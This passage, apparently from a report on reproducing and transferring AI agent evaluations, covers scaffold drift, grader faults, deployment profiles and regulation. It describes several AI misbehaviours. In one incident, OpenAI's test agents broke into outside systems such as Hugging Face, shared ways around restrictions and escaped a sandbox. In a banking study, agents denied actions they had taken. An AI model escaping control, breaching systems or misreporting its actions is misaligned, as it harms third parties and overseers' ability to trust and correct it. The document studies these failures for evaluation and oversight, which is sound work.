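| Model settings | Model, serving software, sampling, seed, date, attempts per task | 0.56 | 0.50 |
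| Cost | Tokens, time or money | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures | Counts of each kind of failure | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers identified its environment by a digest. Several gave a tag for a container image, but someone can later attach the same tag to a different image.

Full marks don't guarantee that readers can rerun an evaluation. AgentBench received the full mark of 1 for model settings because its paper states the sampling method and the number of attempts. But the paper omits the seed, the serving software and the date of the run, and readers need the date if the model's name is an alias.

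The audit was a pilot, and its averages shouldn't stand for the whole field. One person scored each paper once, using only the abstract and the code repository's introduction for OSWorld and MLE-bench. The audit covers papers that introduce benchmarks, not the many later reports that use them. Some marks are also debatable. MBPP, an older programming test, got full marks for cost because it reports the computing used in training, while SWE-bench got zero despite reporting training time. Leaving cost out raises the averages to about 0.47 and 0.71, so the gap remains. Leaving out the scaffold field instead would lower the agent average slightly, to 0.36, contrary to the auditors' suggestion that this field pulls the average down.

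A low score also doesn't mean an experiment was careless. The auditors found omissions but no false statements, and concluded that testing software should record the omitted details automatically.

### When nobody names the scaffold

The audit grew out of an attempt to choose between two SWE-bench Verified scores, one from a paper and one from a blog post, that were about ten points apart for nominally the same model. After an afternoon of reading, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi still couldn't tell whether the results were comparable. One report had used the benchmark's official agent loop and the other a custom one. The maintainers had since moved the official loop's version label, so its exact code was hard to recover.

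A single missing detail about tools can keep a result from reproducing. According to msukhareva, who writes the newsletter AI Realist, a developer tried to reproduce a score of 53.5% on SWE-bench Pro that Qwen had published for one of its models. The agent solved roughly 28% of the tasks with only a command shell, and 50.7% after the developer added a tool for editing files. The confidence interval for the second score included the published one.

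This is a second-hand account of one developer's test, but it fits the earlier evidence that a model may depend on a particular tool. msukhareva concludes that such scores measure the scaffold and not the model. A test of one model can't establish that, because another model might do equally well with the shell alone.

### When the scaffold changes between releases

Naming the scaffold is not enough to make a result reproducible if the scaffold's code changes every few days. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) counted the releases of five open-source programming scaffolds. Four averaged between 10 and 18 releases a week, and the fifth averaged 1.5. Microsoft's code editor VS Code averaged 0.8 over the same period. Two teams that install "the latest version" of one of these scaffolds a week apart will probably test different software.

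To measure what these changes do, the researchers tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a command-line agent from Alibaba. They ran one model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, on their own server so that no provider could change it. Each release attempted the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice, with ten minutes per task. They left out one release because a bug had disabled many of its tools.

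The share of tasks solved ranged from 23% to 39% across releases, with no significant trend (rank correlation 0.21, p = 0.23). But average token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest. Later releases sent longer instructions and tool definitions and made more model calls.

Ben Sghaier and colleagues are too confident in attributing the swings in tasks solved to the scaffold. They base this on finding no systematic difference between the first and second runs, but the two runs of a release disagreed on 12.3% of tasks. If tasks vary independently, this disagreement implies a standard deviation of about 2.5 points for the average of two runs, and the best and worst of 35 identical releases would typically lie about 10 points apart. The observed gap was 16 points, so some releases probably did perform better, but the data can't reliably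 identify which.

The evidence on cost is much stronger. Version 0.1.5 appeared one day after version 0.1.4 and solved the same 26% of tasks, but used 52% more tokens. Its developers had rewritten the search tools and changed how the scaffold presents tool output to the model. Those changes passed all the project's automated checks, which tested whether the code worked, not how the agent behaved. A research team trying to reproduce only the cost of an experiment could be off by about half after a single update.

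The study covers one model and one scaffold. Alibaba may also have tuned later releases for newer models, which would put the fixed model at a growing disadvantage. Even so, a score for "Qwen Code" without a version number could come from any of these systems.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes similar changes in a commercial product. It traces a month of user complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

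| Change in Claude Code | In effect in 2026 | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetful, repetitive behaviour in sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
| Instruction to keep messages short | 16 to 20 April | A 3% drop on one evaluation for two models |

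The API was unaffected, so none of the three changes would have affected a researcher who called Claude Opus 4.6 from another scaffold. Someone who tested Claude Code with its default settings on 1 April and again on 12 April would have tested the same model at two levels of reasoning effort. An ordinary benchmark would probably not have triggered the bug, because its sessions don't sit idle for an hour.

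Anthropic says its own evaluations didn't initially reproduce the problems. Its tests of the instruction to write less showed no regression over several weeks, and the 3% drop appeared only in a broader set of evaluations. Many staff also used builds other than the public one, so their experience was of a different system. The company now plans to have more staff use the exact public build and to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever the system prompt changes.

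Users had some evidence because Claude Code saves its sessions. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had moved from researching a problem first to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in her report, but the symptoms she described resemble those the company later explained.

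### When the scoring rule changes

Two teams can also get different scores from identical runs if they use different procedures to turn run records into a score. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) calls such a procedure a reporting rule. The paper examined 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating models and found that none reported the number of failed, broken or skipped runs next to the main score. It also documented 37 cases in which two pieces of software could give different success rates, costs or times for comparable evidence.

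They then took published outputs and changed only the reporting rule. On τ-bench, the choice of grader moved scores by up to 16.9 points and reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On MLE-bench, where agents enter data-science competitions, the same submissions scored 34.2% if beating the median entry counted as a pass and 13.3% if only a gold medal did.

The MLE-bench gap reflects two different achievements, beating the median and winning gold, rather than an error. Such a gap makes results hard to reproduce when a report gives a "pass rate" without defining a pass. The rule for missing answers is easier to overlook. In a comparison of two GPT-4o agents on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent submitted nothing for 50 of 500 tasks and Agentless submitted nothing for 4. The gap between their scores was 15.6 points if missing answers counted as failures and 13.3 points if they were excluded.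 Scores on simpler tests varied much less. Independent scoring programs differed by one point or less on HumanEval, which tests short programs, and GPQA, which tests science questions.

### A grader with a side effect

Chen found a larger error in a study that used τ-bench's customer-service tasks, in which the agent changes a database, for example by recording a return. The grader checks that the final database matches the one a reference solution would have produced and that the agent told the customer certain facts.

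*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes a fault in how the grader works out the correct database. The grader hashes the database the agent left, then resets it, runs the reference solution and hashes the result for comparison. Its verdict is correct, but it never restores the agent's version, so the database is left in the state the reference solution produced.

The benchmark's runner was unaffected because it uses the returned verdict and doesn't read the database again. Chen's software scored each run in a separate step after the session had ended, when the database already contained the reference solution. This second reading therefore compared the reference solution with itself, so an agent that said goodbye without making any changes could pass the database check. Chen attributes the unsafe side effect to the benchmark and the second reading to the study's own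 software, and doesn't claim that the official runner inflates scores.

Chen had 4,320 saved runs, covering 30 retail tasks, four agents, six models playing the customer, two customer languages and three repetitions. Chen could not reproduce them exactly with new runs, because the provider offered no working seed and did not guarantee that a model would stay the same. So Chen repeated every saved tool call on a clean database and graded the result. All 33,402 tool responses matched the saved ones character for character. The 137 runs that had hit the step limit, and so had never passed through the faulty code, kept their original grades.

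The number of runs that passed the database check fell from 4,194 to 2,883, and overall success fell from 94.3% to 65.5%.

| Agent's model | Original success | Corrected success | Original rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | 4 | 4 |

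The fault raised some agents' scores more than others', so subtracting a constant would not have corrected the ranking. DeepSeek's original lead over Qwen3.7-Plus was 0.28 points, well within noise. After the correction, DeepSeek trailed by 8.8 points (95% interval 2.0 to 15.6). The new top two are 1.2 points apart, too close to rank. The ranking applies only to these 30 tasks and to models served by one provider.

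Recomputing the score from the original pass marks would have given 94.3% every time, and rerunning the study with the same software would have given a similar figure. The records included each agent's actions, so Chen could regrade them and measure the error.

Two simple checks would have revealed it earlier. One scores a finished run twice and requires the same verdict. The other confirms that the database still holds the agent's work after the session ends. Chen built eight such checks and tested them with deliberately broken graders. They detected 54 of the 57 combinations of fault and test setting that behaved differently from a correct grader. Chen designed the faults, so this result doesn't give a detection rate for unknown ones. The method did not work on a second benchmark because that benchmark creates its reference result only inside its own runner, where outside software can't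 obtain it.

### Translating the test

Teams sometimes translate a benchmark and treat the translation as the same test. Chen examined this with the corrected grader and one agent running Qwen3.8-Flash. In τ-bench, the agent reads the company's policy, the tool descriptions and the error messages. Chen translated each into Chinese separately, then all three together, and left the names and order numbers in the database unchanged. The simulated customer wrote in English in half the runs and Chinese in the other half.

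The main measure was collapse, in which the agent sends at least five replies in a row that each have at most two tokens and no tool call.

| Text in Chinese | Runs that collapsed | Change in success, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.81% | |
| Tool descriptions | 0.65% | +9.6 (5.1 to 14.2) |
| Policy | 2.59% | +5.1 (0.8 to 9.4) |
| Error messages | 4.54% | +5.2 (1.3 to 9.1) |
| All three | 1.76% | +5.6 (0.5 to 10.7) |

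Collapse was rarer in every translated version. The Chinese texts were shorter, but padding the full translation to the English length made no detectable difference.

These results don't establish which text matters most. The single-text versions ran at least a day apart from the all-English and all-Chinese ones, and the provider could have changed the model in between. Translating only the tool descriptions gave 1.1 points less collapse than translating everything, but an experiment of this size had only a 17% chance of detecting such a difference. Chen had predicted that the error messages would matter most, but they had the smallest effect on collapse.

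When only the customer's language changed from English to Chinese, the agent's collapse rate in the retail tasks rose from 6.5% to 13.2%. An attempt to confirm this effect in the benchmark's 50 airline tasks failed, as the rate there fell from 9.7% to 4.3%. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two effects (95% interval 7.7 to 16.3 points), so neither result supports a general claim that Chinese makes this agent better or worse. The airline and retail tasks differ in tools, content and difficulty, and it isn't possible to tell from this experiment which of these reversed the effect. Performance on a translated benchmark therefore has to be measured separately, because no simple correction would convert its scores into English ones.

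### What to save and what it costs

A disclosure list is the easiest remedy. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi provide a template for a file that accompanies each score, with entries for the five fields in their audit. They also wrote additions of about 30 lines each that make two open-source agent programs save this file at the end of a run. Documenting another result then takes almost no work. Their checking program tests only the form of the file, so it would accept a temperature of 999. As with a configuration hash, a well-formed entry can still be wrong. A list also leaves out any information about the agent's behaviour that nobody thought to include.

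Answering those questions requires records of the runs. *Claw-Eval* saves the agent's actions, the logs of the services it used and a snapshot of the environment at the end. Its full set of checks found safety violations and failures to recover from errors. A language-model judge without the full set missed 44% of the violations and 13% of the recovery failures. These percentages are accurate only if the benchmark's own findings are correct, but they suggest how much a final answer can leave out.

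Masters and colleagues propose publishing such records in a format called a rollout card. Each card contains the task, the environment, the agent's messages and tool calls, the files it produced, timings and failures. It also lists the parts of the record used for each score, the scoring rule, and what the calculation left out. A reader could then apply a different rule to the same runs.

Published records from GAP, a test of whether agents refuse harmful requests, show that 1,002 of the 4,855 responses with safe text came with a forbidden tool call. Because the records were available, researchers could find this without running an agent again.

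Rollout cards take more work than a list because developers must adapt their software to save the records, and someone must check the records for private data and material whose licence forbids sharing. Publishers can mark on the card what they removed, but outsiders still can't analyse it. Rollout cards also don't stop researchers from choosing a flattering measure, although others can calculate a different one.

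Chen recommends publishing frozen inputs, the exact files an analysis reads, instead of instructions for regenerating them. If those instructions call a hosted model, following them months later may test a different system. Chen's package recalculates the published results without a network connection or a model. Its four data archives total 232 MB, so storage need not be a serious obstacle for text-based agents. Licensing can be an obstacle, though. Chen had to leave out the second benchmark's tasks because their licence forbids sharing them in readable form.

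Saving a run is often much cheaper than repeating it. Masters and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of evaluating the most capable models grows 3- to 18-fold each year. Developers can also keep each old release of a scaffold available for download, and evaluators can turn off automatic updates during a test, but these steps don't preserve the model.

### After a hosted model is withdrawn

When a provider withdraws a model, outsiders can no longer rerun any agent that depended on it, even if they have the scaffold, the tools and a complete manifest. They can still recompute old scores, regrade saved runs with a better grader and look for behaviour the original researchers ignored. But they can't collect more runs to check whether a surprising score was luck, or test the old model in a new scaffold to complete a factorial comparison.

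Saved outputs can't fully replace a model that has been withdrawn. A developer could replay the old responses to a revised scaffold, and this would work as long as the scaffold sent the same context as before. But once the new version shortens a test log or changes an error message, the remaining saved responses were written for a different context, and nobody can know what the model would have written for the new one.

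Open weights avoid this loss. Another team could download the model that Ben Sghaier and colleagues used, install the old Qwen Code releases and rerun the 50 tasks, though different hardware or serving software might change some results. When a commercial model has been withdrawn, researchers can only test a successor. Similar behavior would support the general conclusion, but if the successor behaves differently, they can't tell whether the old result was wrong or the new model is different.

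## When a test result still applies to the deployed agent

Like a researcher whose model has been withdrawn, a company that uses an agent has a score for one system but is running another. The tested and deployed systems often differ from the first day, because testers seldom have the customer's accounts, data and safeguards.

The date-repair agent might earn its score of 60 in an isolated container, with a copy of the repository, a short system prompt and no passwords. The company then gives it an account that can change shared code, connects it to the bug tracker, adds its own instructions and requires a person to approve each change. These differences can make the test results too favorable or too unfavorable. The agent did not damage shared code during the test because it had no access to any, so that result is weak evidence about the deployed version. If it tried to delete files during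 the test, the company's approval rule might now stop it. Its success rate could rise because the bug tracker has useful details, or fall because the company blocks a download that the agent relied on.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent with read-only access in a sandbox as a different risk from the same product with production credentials. A company's documents may not show which one it has. In one of the paper's examples, the policy specifies read-only access, but the agent's credential allows it to write.

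Other differences appear only when the agent is in use. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent may choose its own sources and tools as it works, and that new subagents can join it after certification. Tests run before deployment cannot cover tools that the agent finds later.

### OpenAI's research set-up and its products

In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems, including Hugging Face's, while being tested in a setup that differed unusually widely from OpenAI's products. The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that require a working attack on a software flaw. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI left off the classifiers that block dangerous security work in its products, used lightweight system prompts, and gave some agents far more reasoning tokens than customers can get.

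Those choices affected behaviour as well as skill. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join an improvised message board where they shared ways around the restrictions. The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. A customer's agent would seldom spend so long on a problem that may have no solution.

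OpenAI then built an evaluation of how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task while attempting ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, this rate could fall to less than 1% of the baseline when the same model ran in a production scaffold with the production system prompt.

OpenAI writes that the propensity "can" fall this far, but does not give the underlying rates, the number of runs or the range of results. Its report names the Codex scaffold in one passage and the ChatGPT scaffold in another. The scaffold and the prompt changed together, so their separate effects are unknown. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary for general readers, repeats the figure without the word "preliminary". METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated the incident separately, but did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming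 its claims was outside their scope. Gertler and colleagues add that the result is specific to one evaluation and does not establish a general safety multiplier.

A large relative reduction can also leave a real risk. If the baseline rate were 20%, a 100-fold reduction would leave 0.2%, or 20 cases in 10,000 runs.

The production result also gives no reassurance about the incident itself. The research set-up could reach real systems, so for Hugging Face it was the deployed agent, whatever OpenAI called it. A company that runs a model internally with fewer safeguards also needs evidence about that configuration.

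### The most a model can do, or the product as shipped

OpenAI's two set-ups suit different questions. To learn whether a model could help a determined attacker, an evaluator removes safeguards and gives the model strong tools and plenty of computation. Even then, the result is a lower limit on what the model can do, because someone may later build a better scaffold. A high score is a reason to protect the model's weights and restrict access, but it is a poor estimate of how often an ordinary customer's agent will cause harm.

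A test of the product as shipped keeps the normal prompt, permissions, filters and budgets. It estimates what customers will experience, provided the tasks resemble theirs. But a low rate of harm in this test may depend entirely on the safeguards, so it is weak evidence of how the same model would behave after somebody bypasses them. A developer therefore can't substitute this test for one in which the safeguards are bypassed, or the reverse.

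Many businesses deploy an agent together with people who check its work. *READY or Not* tests this arrangement on 750 clinical-audit cases, in which an agent reads a patient's record and decides, for example, whether a kidney injury followed a scan. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To meet a target of 76% under the study's review policy, people had to check 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Such gaps can arise partly because the policy uses the agent's stated confidence to choose which cases people check. A hospital that compared only the unaided scores would miss this difference in staff time.

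The study chooses the cheapest adequate review policy on one set of cases, then tests it unchanged on other cases. Saved runs are enough for this test if people review only finished work. If a person can intervene during a run, the agent's later steps may change, so the evaluator has to run or simulate the whole process again.

### What carried over in the banking study

*The Harness Is the Model* shows more directly which findings can still hold when the scaffold changes. In 3,120 conversations with customers of a simulated bank, the software scored the agent's actions and counted forbidden actions separately from refusals to take permitted ones.

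Averaged over the models, the share of correct cases ranged from 87.3% when the agent had to search for the policy to 92.1% when a second copy of the model reviewed its actions and messages. Within any one scaffold, the models differed by at most 7.7 points, but changing the scaffold moved the share by more than that for two of the four models. The study's interaction test was inconclusive, which weakens any claim about which model suits which scaffold. A bank would still have reason to retest after changing its scaffold, because it needs to know how often its own agent breaks a rule, and that rate changes even if the new scaffold shifts every model equally.

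The reviewer reduced violations from 9.6% of cases to 6.4%, while refusals of permitted requests stayed about the same (1.6% and 1.4%). A bank that tested the agent without the reviewer and deployed it with the reviewer would have overestimated violations by 50%. The agent used about 1.8 times as many input tokens with the reviewer.

In every scaffold, the agents often miscounted the 14 days customers have to withdraw from a consumer loan, or overlooked an exception for mortgages. They handled only 67% to 71% of these cases correctly, and the reviewer made no difference, probably because it made the same mistakes. On late claims for unauthorised payments, however, the reviewer raised the rate from 69% to 88%. Findings about a model's own weaknesses probably carry over to the deployed agent better than findings that depend on what information the model receives or how its work is checked.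 Even the withdrawal result would no longer apply if the bank added a few lines of ordinary code to count the days.

These results come from one invented bank and four open-weight models of moderate size with reasoning switched off. Several rules in the bank's manual are stricter than the law, so an action that the study counted as a violation may have been legal.

### Identifying the deployed system

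A bank can decide whether a test result still applies only if it knows what it is running now. Hsu and colleagues propose a "deployment identity" with seven fields as a minimum.

| Field | What it includes | For the date-repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name and version | The dated snapshot |
| Scaffold | Version and the policies set in it | Version 2.3.1, with a person approving each merge |
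| Tools | Every tool, including MCP servers and what each one offers | Shell, test runner and bug tracker |
| Credentials and roles | The accounts the agent uses and what they permit | An account that can propose changes but can't merge them |
| Operating environment | Where the agent runs, and who hosts and serves the model | The company's build servers and the model's API provider |
| Accountable owner | The person responsible for the deployment | The head of the software team |
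| Time | When this configuration was in force | From 7 October 2026 |

A system of several agents also needs a record of how they are connected, what each may delegate and how credentials pass between them.

The last two fields in the table, the owner and the dates, don't change the agent's behaviour. The owner decides whether a change needs a new test, and the dates let the company match an incident in the logs to the configuration that caused it. The minimum list has no separate entries for reasoning effort, token budgets or the contents of memory. A company should add them, given how strongly reasoning effort affected OpenAI's agents.

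Hsu and colleagues attach a limited claim to this identity, which they call an Agent Reliability Profile. The claim covers how independently the agent works, the setting it works in, the actions it may and may not take, and the controls around it. In their example, which resembles the date-repair agent, a coding agent may read code, run tests and propose a change, but a person must approve any merge. The claim excludes customer-facing systems and lasts for one month or until a material change, whichever comes first.

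This claim holds only if approval works in practice. If reviewers accept every proposal within seconds, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as more independent than its settings suggest. They propose checking how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and whether they catch harmless but wrong proposals occasionally inserted as a test.

A draft scheme for describing deployed agents separates evidence by where it comes from. A company may declare its configuration, test the agent in its own environment, or have an independent assessor run those tests. A shared benchmark makes results comparable across companies but tests the agent outside its real environment, so each result should list the differences from the deployment in tools, data, permissions and response times. The next step is to compile profiles for real deployments. It is still unknown whether two institutions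 would describe the same agent in the same way.

### Four changes to one agent

Under this scheme, some changes void a profile, some require a partial retest and some have no effect. Changes that normally void it include new kinds of high-consequence action, the removal of an important control, and any change to the model or scaffold that can alter tested behaviour. The last category could cover almost any update. Hsu and colleagues list the choice between full and limited retesting as an open research question.

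A sensible way to decide which results still apply is to ask what each one depended on. Before any change, the company might have found that the date-repair agent solves 60 of 100 tasks, that it obeys the rule against editing tests, that its sandbox blocks writing outside the repository, and that its reviewers catch most bad repairs.

| Earlier finding | New model snapshot | Reworded prompt | New tool that merges code | Library patch |
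|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves 60 of 100 tasks | Test again | Test a sample | Test again | Keep if the model's input is unchanged |
| Obeys the rule on tests | Test again | Test again if the wording affects the rule | Test again, with merging included | Keep if the model's input is unchanged |
| Sandbox blocks outside writes | Keep for the attacks already tried | Keep | Keep for the shell; test the tool | Run the check again |
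| Reviewers catch bad repairs | Check a sample | Keep, but watch for new kinds of error | Test again | Keep |

A *new model snapshot* replaces the model that made every decision in the first two tests, so neither result carries over. The old score is still a useful baseline if the new snapshot attempts the same tasks in the same scaffold. The sandbox finding still applies if testers attacked the sandbox directly, but not if they only observed that the old model never tried to leave. Even a direct test covers only the attacks testers thought of, so a much more capable model is a reason to attack the sandbox again. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, but its agents still escaped by combining previously unknown flaws in a package service.

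A *reworded prompt* leaves the model and permissions the same, and the old score is probably close to right. Su and colleagues rephrased a prompt without changing any of 120 short decisions, but Anthropic's instruction to write less lowered Claude Code's score by 3% on one evaluation. Rerunning a sample of tasks can reveal a serious fault but not a loss that small. In Liu and Han's study, rerunning hard tasks with nothing changed typically flipped 13% of the results. At that rate, chance alone can move a second score on 100 tasks by about 7 points either way. Detecting a true 3-point drop with 80% probability would take roughly 1,100 tasks, each attempted once before and once after the change. If the new wording affects the rule against editing tests, the company should test that rule with tasks where cheating is tempting.

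The merge tool matters most for safety, even if the agent still solves 60 tasks. Before it was added, the agent had no way to merge a bad repair, so any claim that relied on that limit no longer holds. The agent can now both read bug reports from strangers and change shared code. The company needs to test whether a misleading report can cause a merge, whether the approval step blocks it, and whether staff can reverse it. The shell's sandbox may not help, because in scaffolds such as Codex CLI it doesn't cover tools attached through MCP. The company also needs to measure the task score again, because the new tool's definition is added to the model's context and may change which tools the model chooses.

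A *library patch* often leaves everything the model receives unchanged. The configuration hash will differ, but the company can check the effect with little effort by replaying saved tool calls on the patched software, much as Chen did to regrade old runs. If the responses and the requests to the model match the old ones exactly, the behavioural results should still apply. If the patch alters an error message, the company has changed the scaffold and should test a sample of tasks. Permission checks need no model and little effort, and they are worth running after every patch because a tool's powers can change while its definition stays the same, as happened with the DBHub update.

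Small changes can also add up. Ten rewordings might each pass a sample test but together lower the score by more than anyone would accept from a single change. Comparing each release with the last fully tested one, as well as with its predecessor, reduces this risk.

Companies with many agents can reuse some evidence. Hsu and colleagues suggest writing one profile for a shared platform, covering the limits its software enforces on every agent, and having each agent's own profile refer to it. This avoids repeating sandbox and permission tests for each agent, but a flaw in the platform undermines all the profiles.

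An agent can also drift without a recorded change, as its memory grows or its users bring new work. Richard and colleagues therefore want evidence to come with conditions for when it expires and someone responsible for what remains uncertain. Monitoring can help if it records actions. In the banking study, two language-model judges agreed that in 26% of violations the agent took an action and then told the customer it had not. A supervisor who read only the conversation would have recorded these as correct refusals. The customers' scripted follow-up questions may have encouraged these denials, so the rate could be quite different elsewhere.

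### What security certification learned about updates

Security evaluators have dealt with changing products for decades. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard, accredited laboratories evaluate products such as firewalls and operating systems, and more than thirty countries recognise the certificates. Patel's *SoK* (2026) describes how these evaluations go wrong, using public records and experience in one American laboratory between 2019 and 2021.

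A certificate applies to one version of a product, tested in one "evaluated configuration" against a published list of claims. It doesn't cover the next version, other settings or features outside the boundary the vendor drew. The vendor may place even a security function outside that boundary, for example by assuming that the customer's directory will check passwords. Similarly, an agent evaluation may assume an attentive human approver.

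Customers often drift from the evaluated configuration without noticing. To set it up, they follow the vendor's instructions, which can omit steps or include outdated ones, and some settings are lost when the device restarts. Patel reports that even an evaluator with the full test plan sometimes had to reset a device to its factory state. Many administrators never learn that there is a separate guide to the certified settings.

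Updates cause a harder problem because, when a vendor releases a security fix, the customer must either install it and run an uncertified version or keep the certified version with its known flaw. The standard has procedures for extending certificates to minor updates, but they take longer than attackers need to exploit a flaw. Patel doesn't estimate how often customers face this choice.

Agents would strain a certification system like the Common Criteria even more. A Common Criteria evaluation can take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while four of the five coding scaffolds that Ben Sghaier and colleagues counted averaged at least ten releases a week. A company that rents a model may also lose access to its snapshot on a date the provider chooses, whereas the owner of a firewall can keep running the old version.

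Patel proposes that vendors state in advance which updates preserve the evaluated configuration, and that products offer a command that reports whether they are still in that configuration. Both ideas would suit agents well, and an agent's command could compare its current configuration hash with the one attached to the test. Precise certificates remain useful for parts that change slowly, such as a sandbox, even if the whole agent changes too quickly for one.

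### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) also distinguishes minor updates from changes that require a new assessment. Its strictest rules for AI systems apply to high-risk uses, including credit scoring and the screening of job applicants. The provider of such a system must complete a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before putting it on the market. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment.

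Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For a credit-scoring agent, a library patch would rarely qualify. A new model snapshot might, depending on whether the provider planned for it and whether the system still complies. A tool that lets the agent issue loans as well as score applicants would probably change its purpose. Article 25 also moves the provider's duties to anyone else who substantially modifies a high-risk system, so a bank that adds such a tool could take on those duties.

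Article 11 and Annex IV of the EU AI Act require technical documentation that covers the system's version, the other software it interacts with, any third-party pre-trained systems, planned changes, later changes, and signed and dated test reports. Much of the information needed to identify a deployed agent would fit under these headings. But Gertler and colleagues note that the Act doesn't prescribe a common record of the scaffold, so two providers could describe similar agents in ways that are hard to compare.

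An amending regulation has postponed these high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, according to *The Harness Is the Model*. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, the date is 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Many agents fall outside the high-risk rules. The date-repair agent and the banking study's customer-service agent normally would, although consumer-credit, payments and data-protection law still apply to what the banking agent does. In the United States, the federal banking agencies' revised guidance on model risk has excluded generative and agentic AI since April 2026.

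Separate rules cover providers of general-purpose models. Their duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A voluntary code of practice describes one way for providers to meet these duties. Under its safety and security chapter, evaluators of models that pose systemic risks should adapt scaffolding, tools and computing budgets to avoid underestimating what the model can do. They should at least match both the methods available to relevant attackers and the scaffolding and tool access expected in normal use. The code also lists access to additional tools as a change that may require an updated safety report, even if the weights stay the same.

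Europe's reporting rules may still miss some important configurations. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the rules may not cover the internal research model that did most of the work in the July incident, which OpenAI never intended to release.
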